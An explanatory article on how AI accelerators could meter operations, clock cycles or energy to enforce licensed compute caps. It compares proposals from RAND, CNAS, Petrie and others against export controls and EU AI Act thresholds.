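# On-chip operation counters and compute caps for AI accelerators

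## What an accelerator computes and what a compute cap would be

An AI accelerator is a processor specialized for the arithmetic used in artificial intelligence. The best-known examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), such as the H100, and developers train large models on thousands of them at once. A compute cap would limit the total work that one such chip may do. The chip would count its operations and slow down or stop when the count reached a set figure. Researchers have proposed such mechanisms to enforce export controls, domestic regulation or a future treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) grades twenty hardware mechanisms by readiness and puts on-chip metering among those that still need research and development.

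### Matrix multiplication

A neural network consists mostly of layers, and a typical layer turns one list of numbers into another by taking weighted sums. To do this for a batch of examples, the layer multiplies two matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), one holding the weights and the other holding the inputs. This multiplication accounts for almost all the arithmetic. Nvidia engineers Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues put it at 99.8% of the floating-point operations in one layer of a transformer, the network design behind today's language models (*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, 2026). A floating-point operation is one arithmetic step, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. FLOP denotes a count of these operations, and FLOP/s the number per second.

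The dimensions of two matrices determine how many operations it takes to multiply them. Suppose the first matrix has M rows and K columns, and the second has K rows and N columns. To compute each entry of the result, the chip multiplies the K numbers in a row of the first matrix by the corresponding numbers in a column of the second and adds up the products. This takes K multiply-accumulates (MACs), each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running sum. The result has M × N entries, so the full matrix multiplication takes MNK MACs. NVIDIA's *Matrix Multiplication Background User's Guide* counts each MAC as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for a total of 2MNK FLOP.

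A layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs that processes 512 examples together has M = 4,096, K = 1,024 and N = 512, so it requires 2MKN, or about 4.3 billion, FLOP. The factor of two comes from the convention of counting the multiplication and the addition separately, although the hardware performs them as one fused step. Counting fused steps instead would give half the figure for the same work.

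### How fast a chip can go

Nvidia divides its GPUs into multiprocessors, largely self-contained blocks of arithmetic circuits. The H100 has 132 of them. Each multiprocessor contains tensor cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of matrices in one instruction instead of handling numbers one by one. According to Pedersen and colleagues, the tensor cores in one H100 multiprocessor deliver 4,096 FLOP per clock cycle on 16-bit numbers, while its general-purpose cores deliver 256 on 32-bit numbers. Other manufacturers build the same kind of circuit, and AMD calls its version a matrix core.

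A clock signal paces all of this. Each tick is one cycle, and a frequency of 1.83 gigahertz means 1.83 billion cycles a second. The frequency varies because the chip lowers it to stay within its power and temperature limits. When the Nvidia engineers ran a long matrix multiplication on an H100, the frequency varied between roughly 1.20 and 1.56 gigahertz, well under the 1.83 that its tensor cores can reach. The length of a cycle therefore changes, but the most arithmetic the chip can do in a cycle is fixed for a given number format.

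The number format is the way the chip stores a number. Its name usually includes the number of bits, so FP16 uses 16 bits, FP8 uses 8 and FP4 uses 4. Using fewer bits reduces precision, but on recent Nvidia chips each halving roughly doubles the number of operations the tensor cores can do per cycle. Developers choose the format to suit the job, and a single training run can mix several. This complicates counting operations, because an FP8 multiplication and an FP16 multiplication each count as one operation even though the FP8 multiplication is less work. Some rules therefore weight each operation by its number of bits.

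These parts give the chip's peak rate. For the H100 in FP16, multiply the number of multiprocessors by the FLOP each performs per cycle and by the number of cycles per second:

132 × 4,096 × 1.83 billion ≈ 989 trillion FLOP/s

That agrees with the figure Nvidia publishes. In FP8 the peak is twice as high, about 1,978 trillion FLOP/s. The same multiplication works for other chips. Nvidia's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide* uses it to get 312 trillion FLOP/s for the older A100, which has 108 multiprocessors and a 1.41-gigahertz clock.

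A chip's rated speed is a poor guide to how much work it has done, because no real job runs at the peak rate for long. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a chip achieves in practice, and it often falls short because the arithmetic circuits are waiting for data. In the guide's example of the layer described above, the chip performs 315 FLOP for every byte it moves to or from memory when the batch has 512 examples. With a single example it performs about one, and memory speed limits the computation. Other causes include a debugging option that someone forgot to switch off. When Pedersen and colleagues reviewed a group of large internal clusters, utilization in training averaged about 20% over two weeks, compared with the 35–50% they describe as healthy.

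### Limits on speed and limits on totals

Export rules already limit accelerators by speed. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, rewrote the entry for advanced chips in its control list (Federal Register, 2023). The entry uses a measure called total processing performance (TPP), which is a rate despite its name. TPP is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the number format. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800. The entry covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023). It also covers slower chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, so that buyers cannot get around the limit by combining many small chips.

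BIS applied the same measure to whole data centers in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a license for advanced chips if they know that the data center receiving them provides more than 12 million TPP of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That figure is the combined speed of about 760 H100s and doesn't depend on how long a customer uses the chips.

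A cap can also limit the cumulative total of operations, which depends on how long and how hard the chips run. Lawmakers became interested in totals because the amount of arithmetic used to train a model is a rough proxy for what the model can do. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must then assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Ansari describes this threshold as current law in April 2026, and the Act allows it to be changed later.

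US federal rules based on total operations have not lasted as long. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required developers to report training runs above a compute threshold, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Shortly before Trump took office that month, BIS issued what became known as the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a license to export the weights of closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that had taken more than 10^26 operations to train. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) explains that the rule controlled models by total operations and rationed chips by speed, with a quota for many countries of 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. BIS later announced that it would not enforce the rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports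 that the rule of November 2026 formally rescinds it and removes the control on model weights, including the 10^26 threshold.

Each of these totals describes the training of one model across many chips. An H100 at 40% utilization performs only about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP in a year, so 10^25 FLOP would take about 800 of them a full year. Developers report the totals themselves, and Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical means of checking them, which is a large part of the case for counting operations on the chip.

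### The four parts of a cap

Every cap needs a meter that measures use in operations, clock cycles, energy or time, and a memory that stores the total. It also needs a rule that sets the limit and when, if ever, the count resets, and an action, usually a halt or a slowdown, for when the chip reaches the limit.

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) describes a cap simple enough to illustrate all four. The meter is the chip's own count of clock cycles. A regulator issues a license, which is a small file with a digital signature that the chip can verify. The file contains an allowance (10^15 cycles in the paper's example, or a little over six days at 1.83 gigahertz), the identity number of the one chip that may use it, and a number identifying the license. When the chip starts up, it checks the signature and both numbers. It then records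 that the license has been used, in non-volatile memory (which keeps its contents when the power is off), and adds the allowance to its balance. The balance falls as the cycles elapse. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and does not resume computing unless it finds another license.

The memory in this design records the licenses the chip has used but not the unspent balance, so the chip loses that balance whenever the power goes off. To preserve the balance safely, the chip would need storage that it can rewrite but an outsider cannot.

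A cap fails if any one of its parts fails. In Petrie's list of possible attacks, an owner might interfere with the wires that feed the meter, restore an old copy of the memory so that a used license looks unused, run the chip in a way that avoids the check, or disable the halt.

Caps also differ in how long a total lasts. A lifetime cap sets one total for the chip's whole life. The manufacturer can set it at the factory and nobody has to contact the chip again, but the count must last as long as the chip does, and nobody can correct a badly chosen limit. A per-period cap gives the chip a fresh allowance every month or quarter, so the chip needs a trustworthy way to detect when each period ends. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes something similar. It describes operating licenses that the manufacturer or a regulator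 would renew periodically, and attaching an allowance to each renewal would turn them into a per-period cap. Petrie's design is a per-license cap, which allows the chip a stated amount of work for each license it receives, whenever the license arrives. The regulator can stop the chip by withholding the next license, though an owner who has saved up licenses can keep using the chip for a while.

### Four positions

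People who have thought about these designs disagree about what a chip should count, and about whether it should count at all.

Some proposals would count operations on the accelerator itself. One advantage is that legal thresholds already use operations as their unit. CNAS wants chip users to be able to prove how much computation went into a training run, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses licensing regimes for AI chips that could use such a count if the risks came to warrant them. Petrie would meter clock cycles instead. Every AI chip can count them, they closely track time in use, and they are sufficient if the aim is only to switch chips on or off. *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding hardware-enabled guarantees to accelerators. In one version, a separate trusted processor beside the accelerator,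 called a guarantee processor, would do the counting, monitor the accelerator's work and enforce the rules. Others would not build a cap. The blogger struct (2024) compares on-chip controls to digital rights management, the locks that publishers put on films and games.

Much of this disagreement is about questions of fact. Counting operations requires a definition of one operation, which number formats, skipped zeros and faster algorithms all complicate. It also requires accurate counters, but the performance counters in present chips are designed to help engineers debug and tune their programs. Any running total of operations or cycles has to stay intact for years on a chip whose owner may have good reason to want it lower. Even with a perfect count on every chip, it would be unclear what a cap of a given size limits, because a developer who reaches it may be able to spread the same training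 run over more chips.

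## The case for counting operations on the chip

Most proposals for counting operations on an accelerator are part of a licensing scheme. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, described one in *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (January 2024). *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, by O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, summarizes the scheme as having three components: a license for a set amount of work, a meter, and a throttle that slows the chip or shuts it down once the allowance runs out.

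The throttle could restrict one capability, such as moving data to and from memory, or all of them. Ansari reports that in RAND's version, a GPU whose license has expired drops to 1% of its computing performance. An H100 would then have a peak of about 10 trillion FLOP/s in FP16. Its owner could still run small programs and diagnose faults, but a training job that used to take a month would take more than eight years.

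The CNAS report, which Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published in the same month, concentrates on how to enforce such a scheme on the chip and leaves the design of the counter to others. It proposes a security module, a small protected circuit on every high-performance data-center chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware (the low-level software that controls it) was authentic and up to date. It would also check for an operating license where the rules required one. A regulator could then put a limit on operations into the firmware, and an owner who refused the update would lose the use of the chip.

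### What a chip could meter

Kulp and colleagues leave the choice of meter open. Their list includes elapsed time, time switched on, energy, multiply-accumulates and the amount of data sent to memory, along with anything else that helps to distinguish one kind of work from another. O'Gara and colleagues adapt a comparison from the RAND report that pairs each resource with the activity it would indicate:

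| What the chip meters | What the reading would indicate |
|---|---|
| Use of floating-point units | High-accuracy matrix multiplication |
| Use of integer units | High-speed matrix multiplication |
| Data moved to and from memory | Handling of weights, intermediate results and batches of data |
| Data moved between accelerators | Training or running a model on several chips |
| Data moved over PCIe, the link to the host computer | Saving copies of a model, distributed training, loading data |
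| Energy | How busy the hardware is |
| Clock cycles | How busy the hardware is |

Energy use and clock cycles show that a chip is busy, but not what it is computing. Counting the use of the arithmetic units comes closer to the quantity in the legal thresholds, because it measures the matrix multiplication itself. A cap would need to cover both floating-point and integer units, because chips can also multiply integer matrices, and a meter that counted only floating-point operations would miss that work.

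These pairings rest on the judgement of hardware and security researchers, without measured error rates. O'Gara and colleagues list the choice of quantity as an open research question and see a case for metering several at once. An owner who tampered with one meter would then have to make the other readings match, because a chip that recorded very little arithmetic but drew full power for a month would attract attention. Regulators could also use the other meters if AI development came to depend on different resources.

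Some of the measuring hardware already exists. According to Ansari, RAND found that the H100 has performance counters for FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power, and traffic on its links to other chips and to the host computer. RAND suggests adding logic that compares these counts with limits set by a license.

However, these are debugging counters, and a programmer can reset them at any time. A cap needs what O'Gara and colleagues call a secure meter, which the chip's owner cannot alter and which resets only on permitted occasions, such as a license renewal. The meter must also keep its total when the power is off. The H100's counters provide the measurement, but the protection, the persistent memory and the connection to a throttle still need to be designed.

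Ansari compares three ways to build the whole mechanism. Adapting the existing counters is the cheapest, since the circuits are already on the chip. But he considers it the weakest against a hostile owner, because firmware can access the counters. He would use it for domestic regulation, where the companies running the chips cooperate. For international verification, he prefers a separate guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure.

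The remaining design, also by Petrie, spreads the enforcement across the chip. Thousands of small security blocks would each control a piece of essential logic and hold a usage allowance that falls as the chip computes. When a block's allowance ran out, it would halt its piece of logic and the chip would stop working properly. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. An attacker would have to defeat many blocks, although no single enclosure protects them all.

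### Why operations

Supporters of compute thresholds argue from the fact that training a large model takes a large amount of arithmetic. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose that governments be able to pause the largest training runs worldwide, and they call compute an indirect but pragmatic measure of risk. Compute is a number that a regulator can act on before anyone has finished a dangerous model, while tests of a model's abilities come later and can miss dangers that nobody thought to test for. The group also considered memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, which affect what a cluster can train in practice, but judged these too complex and variable to serve as the main trigger.

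If a rule limits total operations, a meter that counts operations can be checked against the limit directly, while a count of hours must first be converted. An H100 working in FP16 performs about 7 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour at 20% utilization and about 1.8 × 10^18 at 50%. A limit of 1,000 hours would therefore allow a cluster at 50% utilization two and a half times as much training per chip as one at 20%, and it would also count hours in which the chip sat idle. Differences between chip models add to the discrepancy, since the peak rate of an H100 is about three times that of an A100. A regulator could avoid undercounting by assuming that every chip always runs at its peak, but a chip at 20% utilization would then be recorded as doing five times its actual work.

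An operation count removes these discrepancies as long as every chip counts by the same rules, including those for number formats. It has less of an advantage over Petrie's cycle-based license than over counting hours, because a clock-cycle meter can be tied more closely to the work of the tensor cores.

An operation count cannot be used to tell whether a chip was training a model or running a finished one, because both consist mainly of matrix multiplication. Counts of hours and cycles have the same weakness. A chip that spends a year answering users' questions uses up its allowance just as a chip in a training cluster does. The total on a chip is therefore a ceiling on what that chip contributed to any one training run. If the totals on all of a developer's chips add up to less than 10^25 FLOP, no training run confined to those chips crossed the EU threshold. If they add up to more, an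 inspector needs other evidence to determine whether one did.

### Enforcement without a network

Once a chip holds a license, it can do everything else locally: add to its total, compare the total with the allowance and throttle itself. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that such a cap would work in air-gapped data centers, which have no connection to outside networks. Staff could bring in the next license on a physical storage device. O'Gara and colleagues note that many leading AI developers are considering air gaps to improve security.

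The drawback for the regulator is that refusing the next license has no effect until the current allowance runs out. An allowance of 10^21 FLOP would last an H100 about 12 days at its FP16 peak and 29 days at 40% utilization. An owner who switched the chip off could keep the allowance indefinitely, unless the license also had an expiry date and the chip had a trustworthy clock.

Smaller allowances shorten the delay but require more renewals. Because each license is for one chip, a cluster of 100,000 chips on monthly allowances would need 100,000 new licenses a month. The files are tiny, but O'Gara and colleagues say that checking licenses at this scale still needs research. A lifetime cap would avoid renewals, but its limit would be fixed. That conflicts with the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues to have an expert panel revise compute thresholds regularly, as better training methods reduce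 the arithmetic needed for a given level of ability.

Enforcement on each chip has an advantage over rules that depend on how chips are connected, because a license applies to a chip wherever it is and whatever it is connected to. Some proposals would restrict the number of accelerators that can exchange data at high speed, so that nobody could assemble a large training cluster without permission. Developers are learning to train models across separate sites with much less communication, which weakens such restrictions. O'Gara and colleagues expect this trend to weaken licensing less.

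### What stays confidential

A local cap could also spare developers from showing their work to a regulator. The meter uses only a count from the arithmetic units, so it does not require access to the program, training data or model weights. O'Gara and colleagues present on-chip enforcement as an alternative to reporting for this reason. If the chip cannot break the rule, the regulator has less need to monitor how the owner uses it. They add that a cap prevents violations that monitoring would detect only afterwards.

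Some information would still get out. A request for a new license suggests that the chip has used up most of the last one, so a series of requests would show roughly how heavily a developer was using its chips. The design by Al Ramiah and colleagues would disclose more. It includes secure digital records of each chip's calculations, which auditors would check periodically or in real time, because a regulator that received no data from a chip might never learn that the chip's meter had failed.

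Developers may themselves want to disclose how much computation they used, for example to prove that a training run stayed below a threshold. The chip would sign its measurements with a private key that never leaves it, and an outsider would check the signature with the matching public key. CNAS suggests taking these measurements inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the chip that protects programs and data from interference by the chip's owner. The recipient would learn how much computation the run used without seeing the code. This discloses far less than inspecting the program would, but only a lifetime cap with no reporting would keep all information on the chip.

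### Tamper-proof FLOP caps

RAND and CNAS treat a limit on operations as one possible use of a more general mechanism, but Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a mechanism specifically for that purpose, which they call a tamper-proof FLOP cap. It would monitor a chip's arithmetic and block further work at a fixed threshold. Manufacturers could build it into new chips or attach a secure module to existing ones. Some versions would permanently disable the chip if they detected tampering.

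Under the proposal, an international body, or a group of governments that trust one another, would set the thresholds and certify the hardware. It would also approve firmware updates, so that nobody could use one to weaken the cap. The designs of the secure processor and its enclosure would be open source, so that every party could check that the same limit applied to all. Inspectors would visit the operators of large clusters where the risk was high.

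The proposal is much less detailed about the engineering. It doesn't specify which operations count, how the meter would read them from the arithmetic units or how it would treat different number formats. It also gives no total for a single chip. The thresholds that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention, such as 10^25 FLOP, apply to an entire training run, and turning one into a limit for each chip requires assuming how many chips the developer has. The group acknowledges the related weakness that a developer could split a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap.

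They rate the caps as difficult to implement, dependent on progress with guarantee processors, and several years of research away. They are more optimistic about licenses that grant a quota of FLOP, which they think manufacturers could add to existing chips within a year through a firmware update. That estimate comes from Petrie, who made it for chips that already have certain security features and for a design that counts clock cycles. It supports the view that a license and a halt mechanism could be ready quickly, but does not establish that a trustworthy FLOP meter could be ready as soon.

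### Commercial precedents

Manufacturers already sell hardware that withholds some of its performance from customers without a license. The example these proposals cite most often is Intel On Demand, a program for Intel's Xeon server processors. The customer buys a processor with certain functions locked and pays later to unlock them, which the firmware can do remotely. According to Ansari, RAND compared its own plan for throttling unlicensed GPUs to this product.

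Nvidia applies a similar rule to virtual GPUs, which let several virtual machines (simulated computers that share one physical machine) use the same graphics processor. According to Nvidia's licensing guide, a virtual machine that starts without a license runs at full capability for 20 minutes and then loses performance. A licensed machine also loses performance if it is out of contact with the license server for longer than its grace period. Full performance returns as soon as the machine obtains a valid license.

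Both products show that customers will accept hardware that depends on a license, and that a vendor can reduce performance and restore it without damaging anything. They are weaker precedents for the meter because neither requires a running total of arithmetic. An Intel license of this kind unlocks a function, and Nvidia's system checks for a valid license. Nvidia's version also relies on software and regular contact with a server, and a cap for air-gapped data centers would have to work without the server.

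The relationship between vendor and owner also differs. A company that buys a Xeon processor has a contract with the vendor and usually wants to keep receiving updates and support. Cheating would save it a fee but risk a lawsuit. The owner of a capped accelerator might be a smuggler with no contract to lose, or a government that regards the extra computing power as a military advantage. CNAS warns that commercial security features are not usually designed to withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access to the chip. It distinguishes owners who would spend little on an attack and fear discovery from those who would spend heavily and not care about being discovered. Ordinary business customers resemble the first group, so the success of a commercial license is little evidence of how a cap would fare against the second.

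### How long it would take

In April 2026, Ansari rated on-chip metering "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but nobody has demonstrated a working prototype. Where his sources disagreed about a mechanism, he used the more cautious rating. The low rating matters most for treaties, because a government that distrusts its rivals has the greatest need for a count they cannot falsify.

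CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading chip companies could complete the necessary development in 18 months to four years. The estimate covers the whole security architecture, in which CNAS expects protection against tampering to be the hardest part, so it does not indicate how long an accurate operation counter alone would take. Ansari reports that the CNAS team allowed another four years for the new chips to become sufficiently widespread.

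Together, the two stages take between five and a half and eight years. If companies began in October 2026, capped chips would be widespread between 2032 and 2034. Deployment takes a long time because old chips remain in use after new ones go on sale. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an accelerator has a working life of about three years, so four years for deployment looks reasonable. Because every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without a meter, they particularly value methods that work on chips already in use.

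Ansari worries that the opportunity could pass in the meantime. A handful of companies in a few countries now make nearly all advanced chips, so a small number of decisions could put a meter in every new accelerator. If chipmaking spreads to more countries over the next decade, some manufacturers may refuse to include one.

CNAS proposes starting before the full design is ready. Exported chips could first receive a simple operating license through a firmware update. The next step would be tamper-evident hardware, where any interference leaves a lasting trace that inspectors can find. Later generations of chips would have stronger protection and need fewer inspections. Governments could also have the features installed without switching them on, which would save years if they later decided they needed a cap.

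Chip companies have little commercial reason to do this work on their own. In its first report, CNAS recommended that the US Commerce Department promise companies that built the security features better access to export markets. In a follow-up that December, CNAS (2024) also called for direct government funding and an assurance that new export restrictions would not apply to chips with an approved set of features.

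## The case for metering clock cycles instead of operations

Export controls pose a simpler problem than compute thresholds. The regulator wants a chip to stop working if it does not approve of the owner, so the chip needs only a rough record of how much it has run since the regulator last approved it. Petrie's 2024 firmware design was built for this purpose and uses the clock cycle as its unit.

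### The license protocol

Each license lists an allowance in clock cycles, the one chip that may use it, and a license number, and the regulator signs it with a private key. The chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The manufacturer signs the firmware, so if an owner substituted another key, the chip would not load the altered firmware.

After starting up, the chip looks in its non-volatile memory for a license and makes four checks:

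1. The identity number in the license matches the chip's own.
2. The license number is higher than that of any license the chip has used before.
3. The allowance is reasonable, and not a negative number, for example.
4. The signature is genuine and belongs to that exact file.

With the second check, the chip has to store only one number to reject every old license. But an owner must load licenses in order, because the chip rejects number 11 once number 12 has been used.

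If no license passes, the chip reports an error, requests more licenses and does not compute. If one passes, the chip records the license's number in secure memory, adds the allowance to the balance and works normally. The balance falls as clock cycles elapse. At zero the chip halts and returns to the first step, so an owner with another license in memory would see only a brief interruption. Petrie would like chips to store several licenses to keep interruptions brief. In a large training run, thousands of chips wait for one another's results, and a single chip without a license could hold up the rest.

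Petrie expected the firmware to be simpler than Nvidia's 2021 restrictions on cryptocurrency mining, because those had to distinguish mining from other work, whereas a cycle count treats every workload alike. He roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, on chips that already verify their firmware, block older versions and have memory that outsiders cannot easily rewrite. He reports no implementation. In September 2026, Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* still described CNAS's similar operating license as a proposal.

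### Four reasons for choosing cycles

Petrie gives four reasons for metering clock cycles instead of operations. Cycles track time in use, which is easy to write rules around. They are enough for switching chips on and off, and every AI chip can count them. Finally, a chip probably has several clocks, and the firmware could compare them to detect tampering with one.

The last reason is the least certain, because Petrie assumes the extra clocks exist without documenting them for any particular chip. He also proposes that a chip whose readings disagree should discard the rest of its current allowance, because an owner could otherwise keep trying without penalty.

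Cycles also have an advantage over a separate timer because the clock paces the arithmetic. An owner who slows the clock to make the allowance last longer slows the computation by the same proportion. This holds only if the meter counts cycles of the clock that drives the tensor cores.

### What 10^15 cycles would buy

The license in Petrie's example grants 10^15 cycles. At 1.98 gigahertz, with 86,400 seconds in a day, it lasts:

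10^15 ÷ (1.98 billion × 86,400) ≈ 5.8 days

The same license would last 7.4 to 9.6 days at the 1.20 to 1.56 gigahertz that Nvidia's engineers recorded on an H100 under heavy load. A chip running continuously at 1.98 gigahertz would need about 62 licenses a year, and a cluster of 100,000 such chips would need 6.2 million.

Petrie says the balance falls "while the chip is in use" but does not define use. If idle cycles count, the license runs out in just under six days at 1.98 gigahertz, whether the chip is training a model or sitting idle. Switching the chip off between jobs would not help, because this design loses the unused balance when the power goes off.

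The amount of arithmetic that an owner gets out of one license varies much more. The tensor cores of an H100 can perform 132 × 4,096, or about 541,000, FLOP per cycle in FP16 and twice as many in FP8. For one license of 10^15 cycles, with idle cycles counted, that gives:

| How the owner uses the chip | Cycles charged | FLOP performed |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | 10^15 | 0 |
| FP16 at 20% of the peak | 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^20 |
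| FP16 at 50% of the peak | 10^15 | 2.7 × 10^20 |
| FP8 at 50% of the peak | 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^20 |
| FP8 at the full peak | 10^15 | 1.1 × 10^21 |

A cycle meter is attractive because it counts every cycle the same, whatever the chip is doing. Nobody has to decide whether an FP8 multiplication counts for as much as an FP16 one, or how to count the multiplications that a chip skips because one of the numbers is zero, a technique called sparsity. Two governments that disagree about both questions could still agree on a number of cycles, and a new number format would not force them to renegotiate.

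The drawback of metering cycles is that a light workload uses up the license as fast as a heavy one. Owners therefore have a reason to move to smaller number formats and tune their software to get more arithmetic from each cycle. Newer chips also do more arithmetic per cycle. In FP16, an A100 performs at most about 221,000 FLOP per cycle, and an H100 roughly 2.4 times as many. Because each license is for one specific chip, a regulator can correct for the chip model, but not for how the owner will use the chip.

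### Embedded off-switches

In the 2024 design, firmware does all the checking, so a single attack on the firmware or its memory could unlock the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) moves the check into the circuits and repeats it thousands of times.

Each of Petrie's security blocks can control a very simple job, such as doing an addition or sending data packets left or right according to the first bit of their address. Petrie calls the arrangement a dead man's switch because the chip stops unless someone keeps authorizing it. He chose it because nobody can reliably send an "off" signal to a chip that is in an unknown place, physically shielded and disconnected from the internet.

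When the chip powers on, the allowance in every block is zero. Each block generates a nonce, a random number used only once, and the chip's owner passes it to the authorizer. If the authorizer approves, it signs a license for that nonce. The block verifies the signature with a public key that the manufacturer wired permanently into the circuit, and then increases its allowance.

An old license fails because it was issued for an old nonce, so a block with a random number generator does not have to record which licenses it has used. The block also stores no secret that an attacker could extract. But the owner must obtain fresh licenses after every restart, and the nonces have to leave the data center, which Petrie acknowledges could worry operators of air-gapped sites. Petrie estimates that the nonces total about 10 kilobytes, which is enough for about 600 blocks at 16 bytes each. Ten thousand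 blocks would need 160 kilobytes.

The circuit that verifies signatures takes up most of a block. A compact version needs about 9,000 logic gates of four transistors each, while the random number generator can be as small as 70 transistors. Each block can therefore stay under 40,000 transistors, and ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the transistors in an H100.

Petrie mainly considers a secret project with a billion dollars and no government backing that tries to unlock at least 10,000 chips without damaging the logic around the blocks. A government attacking chips openly would be harder to defend against, since it may have specialized equipment and know of undisclosed weaknesses in the cryptography. He therefore suggests mixing several kinds of block on each chip, including some that use no cryptography. An owner might also try to write programs that use only parts of the chip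 that no block controls, so auditors would have to check that every path through the layout passes several blocks.

Each block's allowance falls by one "for each authorized computational operation", which in Petrie's flow chart means each time the block does its job, not each clock cycle or FLOP. A block that routes packets would count packets, one that adds numbers would count additions, and an idle block would count nothing. The allowances would therefore run down at different rates, and the first block to reach zero would make the chip's results faulty. Petrie does not specify how many operations a license should grant. He instead estimates how often blocks would need new licenses, which is daily for most designs and monthly for the blocks without cryptography.

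Petrie's 2025 paper presents a design but no prototype or simulation. Work at Princeton University has gone further on two parts of the design. Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, implemented an off-switch for two GPU designs in register-transfer-level code, from which engineers generate circuits. The switch authenticated commands correctly and rejected replayed ones. Each authentication took about 1,376 clock cycles, less than a microsecond at 1.98 gigahertz, and the circuit increased the GPU's area by less than a millionth. However, this switch has no allowance and waits for a command from a trusted monitor, so an owner who could block the command would keep the chip running. A dead man's switch avoids this problem.

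A compute cap also has to define what a chip does when its allowance runs out. Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, object that a full shutdown also stops harmless work on the same chip. They simulated an A100 running language-model workloads while they restricted its L2 cache, a memory that all the multiprocessors share. Cutting the cache to an eighth of its size reduced performance by up to 80% when the model was processing a prompt, but had almost no effect when it was generating an answer. Making the cache respond eight times more slowly reduced performance mainly when the model was generating an answer. A cycle meter could trigger this kind of slowdown as easily as a halt.

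### Energy and time

Metering energy or elapsed time also avoids the need to define an operation. An H100 rated at 700 watts would use about 98 kilowatt-hours in 5.8 days at full power, so a license could grant that much energy instead of 10^15 cycles. An idle chip draws much less power than a busy one, so it would use up its license more slowly.

Processors already keep energy totals. *HPC HW Power Monitoring*, a guide to power measurement on high-performance computers, describes CPU registers that add up energy use in raw units, which software converts to joules. A register returns to zero when it fills up or the processor resets, so a cap would need firmware that reads the register often and stores the running total where a reset won't erase it.

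Inspectors could check an energy meter from outside, which they cannot do with a cycle meter. Data centers already meter their electricity, and the chips' totals should not exceed the site's consumption. Ansari reports that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, an average of 150 kilowatts. He adds that power readings cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modeling, and he found no published error rates for attempts to do so. Efficiency gains are a more serious weakness for a cap on all use of a chip. A newer chip or a smaller number format gets more arithmetic out of each kilowatt-hour, so a fixed energy allowance would permit more computation as the technology improved.

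A license based on time could count either the hours the chip is switched on or the days on the calendar. Counting hours switched on is close to counting cycles when the clock frequency is steady, and a regulator would learn equally little about the workload from either. Calendar time keeps running when the chip is off, so licenses would expire and owners could not save them up. Petrie's 2024 design has no expiry date, so it needs another way to prevent hoarding. He suggests that before issuing more licenses, the regulator could demand signed evidence from the chip that it had used the earlier ones.

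In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe time-limited licenses that a regulator could revoke by refusing to renew them. They note that if a chip needed an unexpired license to do anything, the license would effectively be a remote off-switch. They would soften this by always allowing a basic set of safe actions.

Calendar time is difficult to track because the clock has to keep running when the chip has no power and resist attempts to set it back. A cycle meter needs neither the real-time clock nor the secure power source that O'Gara and colleagues include among the components hardware mechanisms could use.

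### The objection from compute thresholds

People who want chips to count operations can accept that a cycle meter would switch chips on and off, but they object that it cannot express a compute threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a taxonomy of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, defines this threshold as the amount of compute above which a violation becomes possible, and specifies it in total FLOP or FLOP/s. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 total FLOP and prohibit post-training, the further training of an existing model, above 10^23. Al Ramiah and colleagues want licenses to be budgets in FLOP, so that a training run above a certain size could continue only with renewed approval.

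A cycle count can be converted into a maximum number of FLOP, but most owners achieve far less than the maximum. Without sparsity, a license for 10^15 cycles allows an H100 up to 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP in FP8. To be certain that a developer stayed below the treaty's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP, a regulator could therefore issue only nine licenses in total for the developer's chips. A developer working in FP16 at 20% utilization would use up all nine after about a tenth of the permitted FLOP. That developer would need 92 licenses to reach the threshold, but the same 92 licenses would allow almost 10^23 FLOP at the FP8 peak.

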